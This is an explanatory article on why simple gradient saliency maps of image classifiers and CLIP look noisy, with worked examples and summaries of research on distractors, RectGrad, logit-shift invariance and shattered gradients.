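# Why simple gradient saliency maps are noisy, and how changing the prompt tests an explanation

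## What is a simple gradient map, and where does a text prompt enter it?

A simple gradient map is an image showing how strongly a neural network's output responds to each pixel of an input image. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one number for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". To draw the map, one picks one of those numbers, calculates how fast it would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, repeats this for every pixel, and displays the results as an image. People use these maps to check what a model relies on, for instance whether a network that classifies X-rays responds to the lung or to a label in the corner of the film.

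For deep networks, the map is usually noisy, with bright dots scattered across both the object and the background. Researchers still disagree about what causes this noise and how much of it reflects how the network actually works.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the technique to deep image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classification, published in 2010. The map now has other names, including saliency map, sensitivity map and vanilla gradient. Its definition has not changed, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it, with a warning that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

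### The definition, with three pixels

An image is a list of pixel values x, and its score S(x) is the single output number that the map should explain. The simple gradient map at an image x₀ is the list w of partial derivatives ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network, so the map takes very little computation.

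The motivation comes from linear models. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would tell us how much that pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀)

So the map holds the weights of a linear stand-in for the network, good only in the neighbourhood of x₀.

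An image of three grey pixels, each valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might have the score S = 0.5x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃². At x₀ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), the score is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56, and the derivatives are 0.5, −2 and 1.2. The linear approximation based on these derivatives is much more accurate for small changes than for large ones. If all three pixels brighten by 0.01, the predicted change in score is −0.003 and the true change is −0.0029. If only the third pixel changes, from 0.6 to 1, the predicted gain is 0.48 and the true gain is 0.64.

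Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw class score rather than the probability that the network reports. They note, about a companion technique in the same paper, that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that assign each part of the input a number for how much it mattered, and conclude that none is free of assumptions. The simple gradient map relies on the assumption that a pixel matters to the extent that a small change to it changes the score.

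### From derivatives to a picture

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and keep the largest of the three. If a pixel's derivatives are +0.9, −0.8 and +0.1, the heatmap shows 0.9, a bright dot. But when all three colour values increase equally, their effects mostly cancel and the score rises at a rate of only 0.2.

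The discarded sign shows whether the score rises when the pixel's value is raised (positive) or lowered (negative). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) draws its maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative derivatives. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, so the sign reflects the lighting more than the ball. The sign is informative, however, for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

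Others think taking absolute values discards too much information. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes two separate pictures, one for the positive derivatives and one for the negative. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the simple gradient map out of their comparison because absolute values hide whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class. Absolute values also make maps misleading to compare. Two scores with exactly opposite derivatives produce the same picture, even though every small change to the image that raises one score lowers the other.

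Drawing the map also requires choosing how to convert derivatives to brightness. A handful of pixels often have derivatives far above the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. Without a cap, the map can come out almost entirely black. Scaling each map to fill the full brightness range also removes information about the overall size of its derivatives, so the map for a score that hardly reacts to the image can look as bright as the map for one that reacts strongly.

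### Sensitivity is not contribution

The derivative measures sensitivity, or how a tiny change to the pixel would affect the score. A reader of a heatmap usually wants to know the contribution, or what the pixel's current value added to the score. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel has by far the largest derivative, but it is nearly black and lowers the score by only 0.2.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish how sensitive an output is to an input from how much that input contributes to it. Suppose final capital is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An extra dollar adds $10 to final capital if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a pixel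 with a large derivative as one the network is "looking at", which suggests contribution, although the derivative measures sensitivity.

Gradient times input is one of two well-known methods that try to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, which gives the exact contributions when the score is linear and black is the point of comparison. But Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

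*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients. For each pixel, the method averages the derivative of the score along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference in the pixel's value between the two. These products add up to the difference in score between the real image and the baseline.

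| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Brightness in the map | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients (black baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | | 0.92 | 0.56 |

Ordered by the size of their simple gradients, the pixels rank 2, 3, 1. Integrated Gradients reverses that order to 1, 3, 2, and its total matches the score of 0.56. Gradient times input overshoots the score because it treats the curved third term as straight.

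An input's contribution to the score can differ completely from the score's sensitivity to it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the derivative is zero, although the score is 1 entirely because of the input. Terminology also varies. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reserves the word "saliency" for contribution and describes plain gradients as measuring sensitivity, while most of the field calls the plain gradient a saliency map.

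Grad-CAM loses fine detail instead. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are coarse grids showing where in the image the network detected various patterns. They average the gradient over each feature map to get its weight, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero. This produces a soft heatmap of 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, which they enlarge to cover the image.

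### Where the text comes in

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, and the user chooses which class's score to differentiate. CLIP instead scores an image against a text prompt. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has a text encoder and a separate image encoder, which is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them). Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same fixed length, and CLIP rescales every embedding to length one. The dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is then the cosine of the angle between them. Each training step adjusted CLIP to raise the cosine for the true pairs in a batch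 of 32,768 and lower it for the billion or so mismatched combinations.

To classify a photograph, one writes a prompt for each candidate, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the prompt with the highest cosine. *Robust CLIP* (2024) spells out what this means formally: every prompt t defines its own score on the image,

S_t(x) = I(x) · T_t

where I(x) is the unit-length image embedding and T_t the unit-length text embedding. A score of its own means derivatives of its own. The same photograph, in the same network, therefore has one simple gradient map for "dog", another for "lawn", and another for any sentence one cares to type. Such a map is a text-conditioned heatmap.

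The image encoder computes I(x) without using the text prompt, which enters only at the final dot product. By the chain rule, the derivative of that dot product with respect to a pixel is a weighted sum of the derivatives of the image embedding's components, and the text embedding supplies the weights. The full table of those component derivatives, the Jacobian, depends only on the image and the encoder, so changing the prompt changes only the weights.

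CLIP also multiplies its cosines by a learned constant during training, but this scales the whole map evenly without changing its pattern. Converting the cosines into probabilities over a set of prompts can change the pattern, because the map then depends on the other prompts too.

If a prompt names an object, one can test whether the heatmap highlights it. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game for this purpose. The game counts a hit if the highest point of the heatmap lies on the named object and a miss otherwise, then reports the share of hits. Because it tests only location, any method that marks whatever stands out will get a hit for "dog" in a picture of one dog on an empty lawn, even if the mark is unrelated to the model's score for "dog".

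### Three things people call noise

In the everyday sense, a noisy map looks speckled. Smilkov and colleagues describe maps that highlight pixels which seem randomly selected to a human eye, but they leave open whether those pixels are central to the network's decision.

Another complaint is that the map can change a lot when the image hardly changes. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives of a single pixel while gradually adding a fixed pattern of faint random noise to an image. The first and last images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the sequence correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole map. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* reports that small adversarial changes to an image can also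 shift the highlighted pixels without changing the prediction.

The most serious criticism of a saliency map is that it has no relation to the model's decision. The standard comparison is an edge detector, which outlines objects neatly without using a trained network. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) shows that taking absolute values inside a network layer, before adding up its channels, can produce maps that recover the salient objects in an image but are unrelated to the output being explained.

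A map can have one of these faults without the others. If a score is linear and its weights jump irregularly from pixel to pixel, its map looks like television static. But the map is perfectly stable, because the weights are the same for every image, and it gives the exact effect of every pixel. A second score might take the larger of two smooth weighted sums, one over the left half of the image and one over the right. Its maps have no speckle, and each is correct for its own image, but near a tie an invisible change to the image can flip the map from one half to the other. The edge detector's outline is clean and fairly steady, but it contains no information about the network. We therefore can't tell whether a map is a good explanation from how clean it looks alone.

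Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, plotted the simple gradient map of CLIP's similarity score and found that it looked largely random. The map also barely changed when they swapped the prompt, even though each prompt defines a different score.

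## Do the scattered bright pixels show what the network uses?

A speckled map may accurately show that the network depends on pixels scattered across the object and the background. It may look wrong to us only because we expect networks to rely on the object. Smilkov and colleagues raised this possibility alongside their own explanation. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), by Kim, Koo and colleagues, calls it the hypothesis of truthful saliency maps and argues against it. If the hypothesis is right, cleaning up a map removes information about what the network uses.

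### The case for taking the speckle literally

Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding, so the score really is sensitive to the bright pixels. Of all faint changes of the same overall size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), the one that raises the score most has the pattern of the gradient. Adding a faint copy of the speckle to the photograph therefore raises the score more than adding an equally faint copy of the object's outline.

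These tiny effects can add up to a large change in the score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If the score's derivative with respect to each number is 0.01 in size, and we shift each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the total rise is about 15 under the linear approximation. People can use this to build an adversarial example, which is an image altered too faintly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it.

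Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the invisible patterns in adversarial examples carry real information about the classes or are just glitches. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look random, with dogs labelled "ship" and trucks labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

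A little of that accuracy could have come from visible features that shifted slightly towards the new label. In a second version, a fixed rule turned each old label into a new one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible features would then get the test photographs wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Methods that force an explanation to look sensible hide features the network uses.

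Their experiment shows that faint patterns spread over a whole image can carry information about the class, but not that any particular bright dot does. Some adversarial examples carry no such information. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial changes from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one network's weights. We can't tell from a gradient map whether its speckle reflects useful patterns or bugs.

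Training affects the speckle too. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples have much sparser maps, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to an implicit penalty on the summed absolute derivatives. (Gong and colleagues used a form of this training on CLIP.) The maps are calculated the same way for both kinds of network, so the calculation alone can't cause the speckle. But the penalty applies to every derivative, whether or not it helps with classification, so we can't tell from a cleaner map whether the old speckle was useful.

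### A large weight on an uninformative input

A model can depend heavily on an input that contains no information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers often train a linear classifier on brain signals from many electrodes and assume that an electrode with a large weight picks up the brain activity of interest. That assumption can be wrong, and a surgeon who relied on it could operate in the wrong place.

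Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest s plus some interference d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the interference:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best linear model subtracts the second input from the first, x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are (1, −1). Suppose s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the interference is 3. The inputs are then (4, 3) for the first class and (2, 3) for the second, and the model returns +1 and −1. The second input is 3 in both cases, so it carries no information about the class, yet a simple gradient map shows both inputs equally bright.

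An input like x₂ carries no class information, but the model uses it to cancel interference in another input. Such an input is a distractor, sometimes called a suppressor variable. A distractor can even get a larger weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ on average in x₁ but not in x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Alone, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and x₂ has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 and weights x₂ twice as heavily as x₁.

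The map is right to highlight x₂ if we want to know what the model relies on, but misleading if we want to know where the evidence for the class lies. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. By that standard x₂ is unimportant, and many popular methods did poorly on the paper's synthetic test data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) includes simple gradients among the methods with this problem. But someone debugging the model would want to see x₂ highlighted, because if the second electrode falls off and reads zero, the model returns 4 instead of 1.

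Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the example to image networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, pointing out that the interference largely determines the direction of the weights. If the second channel picked up the interference twice as strongly, so that x₂ = 2d, the best weights would become (1, −½). The map would change even though the class and its signal had not. Finding the signal requires data as well as the model, because one has to measure how each input varies with the output. In the example, this gives (1, 0). Their method, PatternNet, estimates these signal directions for every neuron and uses them in place of the weights in the backward pass.

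Kindermans and colleagues also tested whether a real network behaves like the example, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted the estimate, and checked how well a linear readout could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. The neuron's own weights worked to some extent as a signal direction in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. Directions learned from data did far better. They take this as a sign that much of the network's computation goes toward cancelling interference. However, they tested single neurons, so we don't know how much of the speckle in a finished map comes from distractors.

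The effect also requires interference that several inputs share. If each input had its own independent noise, no choice of weights could cancel it, and the best weights would point along the signal. Photographs have a lot of shared variation because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. A model that cancels this variation by subtracting neighbours from each other would have weights that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, which would look like speckle in a map of absolute values. This extrapolates from the linear case, but if it holds, some of the speckle accurately shows a filter that the network needs.

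Ilyas and colleagues show that, in a linear problem with correlated noise, adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line between the two class averages. This may be part of why robust networks have more readable maps.

### Gradient on a patch of random pixels

Kim and colleagues tried to refute the truthful hypothesis. They replaced the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network reached 73.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for the same design trained on intact images. The patch could not help with classification, but the gradient maps were still clearly nonzero inside it, even in an inner 8-by-8 area that they chose to allow for the reach of the first layer's 3-by-3 filters.

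So a pixel can have a nonzero derivative without holding any useful evidence. But the experiment doesn't show that the derivative is wrong. At least in the version Kim and colleagues used to compare methods, every image had the same patch, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to changes there. Its filters slide over the whole image and respond to edges in the corner as they do elsewhere. Changing a pixel in the patch would therefore change the score, as the map indicates. Kim and colleagues also caution that some of the noise may not come from irrelevant features.

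Kim and colleagues next looked at how much the background matters inside the network. They marked which pixels belonged to the object in 100 correctly classified images. Then they blanked out activations at intermediate layers in random order, over either the object or the background, and tracked the gap between the correct class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and the highest logit among the other classes. Removing object features affected this gap more than removing background features. Yet when they looked at the feature maps, the network seemed to pass on both kinds of feature about equally often. They left counting them for later work.

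From this they hypothesized that some gradient reaches the background pixels because irrelevant background features activate units in every layer. The networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise, whether or not its activity had anything to do with the class. In Inception v4, a larger network trained on ImageNet, they saw that the background gradient was relatively small near the output and grew toward the input. They attribute this growth to the repeated multiplications in the backward pass.

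Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a cleaner test for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset stacks two squares in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless pattern of lines. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless square left almost every prediction unchanged. The gradient maps of normally trained networks still highlighted both squares. When the digit was always on top during training, the maps highlighted only the digit.

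The maps in the original test therefore marked places where a digit could have been, as well as the place where it was. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They proved that, for a simplified version of the data and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal (maximum-margin) classifier whose gradient is equally large on every block where the signal can occur and zero on blocks where it never does. This is reasonable for a derivative, since a signal appearing in any block where it can occur would affect the score. But it differs from the distractor example, where blanking x₂ ruins the prediction, because here the network doesn't need the highlighted square that lacks the digit.

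Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels in photographs by the size of their gradient, which sets their brightness in a saliency map. They kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels and trained new networks on what was left. With standard ResNets, the kind of network people usually want to explain, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy than the highest-ranked ones when fewer than 40% were kept. This held on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, so brightness was a misleading guide to where the class information was. A simpler network on photographs of house numbers showed the opposite.

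### RectGrad and what a cleaner map proves

If irrelevant units let noise through, an obvious remedy is a stricter condition at each ReLU. Kim and colleagues' method, RectGrad (short for Rectified Gradient), multiplies a unit's activation a by the gradient R that reaches it from the layer above. It lets the gradient through only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

if a · R > τ, pass back R; otherwise, pass back 0

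The product approximates how much the unit raised the score. Each layer's threshold is a chosen percentile of its products. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for their visual comparisons, so only about the top 2% of units in each layer pass any gradient back. Finally, the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with a single layer whose output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, plus a constant. The activations are (3, 2, 1, 0), so the four terms are 3, 20, −100 and 0. Ordinary backpropagation passes back gradients of 1, 10 and −100 through the three active units. With the threshold set to keep one unit, RectGrad keeps the second, which raised the score most. But the four terms add up to −77, mainly because of the third unit. Kim and colleagues defend leaving it out by arguing that the network picks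 the class with the highest score, so the units that raise a score matter most. The resulting map omits evidence against the class by design.

To test the maps quantitatively, they removed either the pixels that each method ranked highest or those it ranked lowest, then retrained networks on what was left of the CIFAR-10 images. The table summarises accuracy across several levels of removal, and lower values are better in both columns.

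| Method | Highest-ranked pixels removed (area under the accuracy curve) | Lowest-ranked pixels removed (area over the accuracy curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Simple gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The simple gradient map did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad barely beat gradient times input in the first column, where each accuracy is an average over only three networks, but it was well ahead in the second. So RectGrad finds pixels that hold class information. However, retraining measures what a new network can learn from those pixels, and the original network may have used something else. If we kept only x₂ from the distractor example, a new model would learn nothing from it, even though the original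 model can't work without it.

Clean maps alone prove very little, because a rule that blocks 98% of the units in every layer will produce sparse maps whatever the cause of the noise. With the threshold at zero, RectGrad becomes Guided Backpropagation times input, and Guided Backpropagation is known for sharp maps that hardly depend on the class. Kim and colleagues checked for this problem by altering images adversarially. RectGrad's maps often changed a lot, but sometimes they hardly changed.

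The final multiplication by pixel values also makes the map depend on how those values are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) recoded handwritten digits so that pixel values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. This changed the gradient-times-input map but not the simple gradient map.

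### A logit can change without changing any probability

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, question the score that most maps explain. A classifier converts its logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Suppose we choose any function of the image, g(x), and add it to every logit fᵢ(x). This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same on every image. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where ∇ means the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

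Suppose the logits of two classes have gradients (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) over three pixels, and g has the gradient (0, 50, 0). Adding g to both logits changes the map for the first class from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 50, 1). The second pixel is now by far the brightest, although a small change to it affects neither probability.

The difference between two logits is immune to this, because g cancels:

(f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂

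In the example, the gradient of the difference is (2, 0, 0) both before and after. The third pixel's entry is zero because that pixel raises both logits equally and so favours neither class. The subtraction has to come before any absolute values are taken, or the shared terms won't cancel. Terms added equally to every logit also cancel in the gradient of a log probability, which equals ∇fᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients.

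Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits protects only against a shift that all logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the derivative for a pixel can change by up to 10. A similar ripple in only one of the two logits would also distort the gradient of their difference.

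This shows that a network could contain a large g without any effect on accuracy, but not that real networks do. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why real maps have any structure at all. They note that exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, can be treated as a probability density over images of class i, or roughly as a measure of how typical an image is of that class. The gradient of the logit then points in the direction that makes the image more typical. They call this density model implicit because nobody trained the classifier to have one. They hypothesize that maps look meaningful to the extent that this model matches the real distribution of images.

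To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) in four ways: ordinary training; score matching, which pulls the implicit density towards that of the data; the reverse, which they call anti-score-matching; and a penalty on large gradients. To judge the implicit density, they altered random images step by step to raise a chosen logit, then counted how many of the results a separate network recognised as the intended class.

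| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks had the most readable maps, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest. Yet the anti-score-matched network classified more accurately than the score-matched one, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily have more readable maps. The density explanation is less certain, because the plain gradient penalty produced the best generated images even though it is not designed to match the density. Smoother scores might account for the improvement instead.

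Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt the truthful hypothesis. They used the maps of all four networks to choose pixels to delete from the images, then measured the ordinary network's accuracy on what was left. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that could be deleted with little loss of accuracy. If the speckle showed which pixels the ordinary network depends on, that network's own maps should have done best. Deleting a pixel is a large change and the gradient describes only small ones, so the maps could still be accurate about small changes. But most readers want to know which pixels the network uses, and the maps don't tell them that.

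### Correlated features

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that the map blurs when several internal features encode much the same thing, because the gradient spreads over all of them. During training, their method transforms the features to remove correlations (called whitening) and penalises any that remain. It also hides the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give the same answer without them.

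The SaliencyDecor paper masked pixels in handwritten digits in order of saliency and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower value means the map found pixels the network needed. The area was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for an earlier method that uses gradients to guide training without removing correlations, and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. With SaliencyDecor, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.1%.

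The drop from 4,459 to 3,707 is the best evidence here that correlation matters. But the two figures come from different networks, and a steeper fall in accuracy could also mean that the network depended more on a few pixels. Karkehabadi and colleagues trained a network with whitening alone, but they report only its accuracy, which fell to 81.4%, not the quality of its maps.

The proposed mechanism doesn't apply when two internal features copy the same pixel, because the chain rule adds their gradients together again at that pixel and nothing spreads. Correlation can affect the map when the features depend on different pixels. For example, if two pixels have the same value in every training image, weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) or (11, −9) would all give the same outputs on those images but very different maps. Each map would be exact for its network, but its pattern would still be partly arbitrary.

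### How much of the truthful hypothesis survives

The speckle accurately shows how the chosen score responds to tiny changes in the image, and none of these experiments found an error in the derivative. Some of the speckle probably also reflects things the network relies on, including predictive patterns that people can't see and inputs that cancel interference. A method that shows only the object would leave out these patterns and inputs.

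A bright pixel does not show that the evidence for the class is there. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits removes one source of error, the part of the gradient that affects no probability. It does not remove the errors caused by distractors or by places where evidence could have appeared but didn't. Separating these two requires blanking out the region and checking whether the prediction holds. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes to the speckle in an ordinary photograph's map.

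Even when read literally, a saliency map applies to a very narrow range of images. Smilkov and colleagues measured gradient swings large enough that a map can be accurate for one image and wrong for another that looks identical.

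## How do depth, ReLU units, saturation and random initialisation make gradients erratic?

In a ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each layer computes weighted sums of the layer before it, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. This makes the network piecewise linear. The space of possible images is divided into regions where the gradient is constant, and the gradient jumps at the borders between them, where a ReLU switches on or off.

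A small change in input can sharply change the gradient even with only two pixels and two ReLU units. Suppose the score is S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.50), both units are active and the gradient is (4, −2). At (0.50, 0.51), the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1). Each pixel changed by only 0.01 and the score by 0.03, but the derivative with respect to the first pixel fell from 4 to 1.

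Smilkov and colleagues proposed that meaningless local jumps like this produce the speckle, an idea called the discontinuity hypothesis. They offered it as a conjecture and asked for more evidence. Kim and colleagues later objected that neither this hypothesis nor its rival, that saturation causes the speckle, had been tested. The existence of jumps isn't enough to confirm the discontinuity hypothesis, since a network could have millions of borders with only a tiny jump at each.

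### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They wanted to understand why very deep networks are hard to train, not to explain saliency maps. Their simplest networks took one number and returned one number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it showed what they call shattering, where the derivative looked like white noise and its value at one input was almost no guide to its value at the next.

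By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over all paths through the network from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the fraction of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second.

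Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. So half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. Over L layers, the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share is (1/2)^L, which is about 0.001 after ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decay. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's ReLUs. The bypass is the same for both inputs, which raises the shared fraction per layer from 1/2 to 3/4 and the correlation after ten layers to 0.056. Practical networks with skip connections also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals to a standard mean and spread. With both techniques, the correlation falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1,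 or 0.7 if each layer's output is multiplied by 0.1 before it is added to the bypass. In a plain network of that depth, it is indistinguishable from zero.

The (1/2)^L result applies to pairs of inputs that share active units only as often as chance would predict. Two nearly identical photographs share far more. If 95% of the units active for one were also active for the other, the same calculation would give a correlation of 0.29 after 24 layers and 0.08 after 50, a much slower decline. The only evidence on nearby inputs comes from the networks with a single input number. For photographs, Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across 256 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The correlations disappeared quickly with depth in plain convolutional networks but were still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

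The analysis of shattered gradients holds at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. Saliency maps usually explain trained networks, so the analysis doesn't establish that shattering makes these maps noisy, though people often cite it as the reason.

The other gap is that shattering is variation in the gradient from one input to another, while speckle is variation from one pixel to the next within a single map. The networks with one input number have only one "pixel", so their maps can't be speckled. Speckle can also occur when the gradient is the same for every input, as in the linear score whose map looks like television static.

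### From jumps to speckle

When a ReLU switches on, it adds a pattern of derivatives to the map. If these patterns are smooth across the image, the map stays smooth however often units switch. To explain a speckled map by jumps in the gradient, one must also show that the added patterns vary sharply between neighbouring pixels.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to supply this step in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a trained network as a sum of comparisons between the input image and the training images. Earlier theoretical work found that the comparison function for ReLU networks closely resembles exp(−|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two images. This function has a sharp peak at Δ = 0, whereas a smoother alternative, exp(−Δ²), has a rounded one.

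Now move along a row of pixels in the image and compare each with the same pixel in a training image. Somewhere along the row, the image probably goes from darker than the training image to brighter. The slope of the sharp function jumps there, and the slope of the rounded one passes gently through zero:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference Δ | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
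| Slope of exp(−\|Δ\|) | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.98 |
| Slope of exp(−Δ²) | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The argument implies that sharp changes in the score become sharp edges in the map. But its calculation compares the images one position at a time, while the paper defines its comparison functions by the overall distance between two images. Under that definition, each pixel's derivative is proportional to the difference between the images at that pixel and passes smoothly through zero, even for the sharp function. The argument is therefore better as a motivation for the paper's experiments than as a proof.

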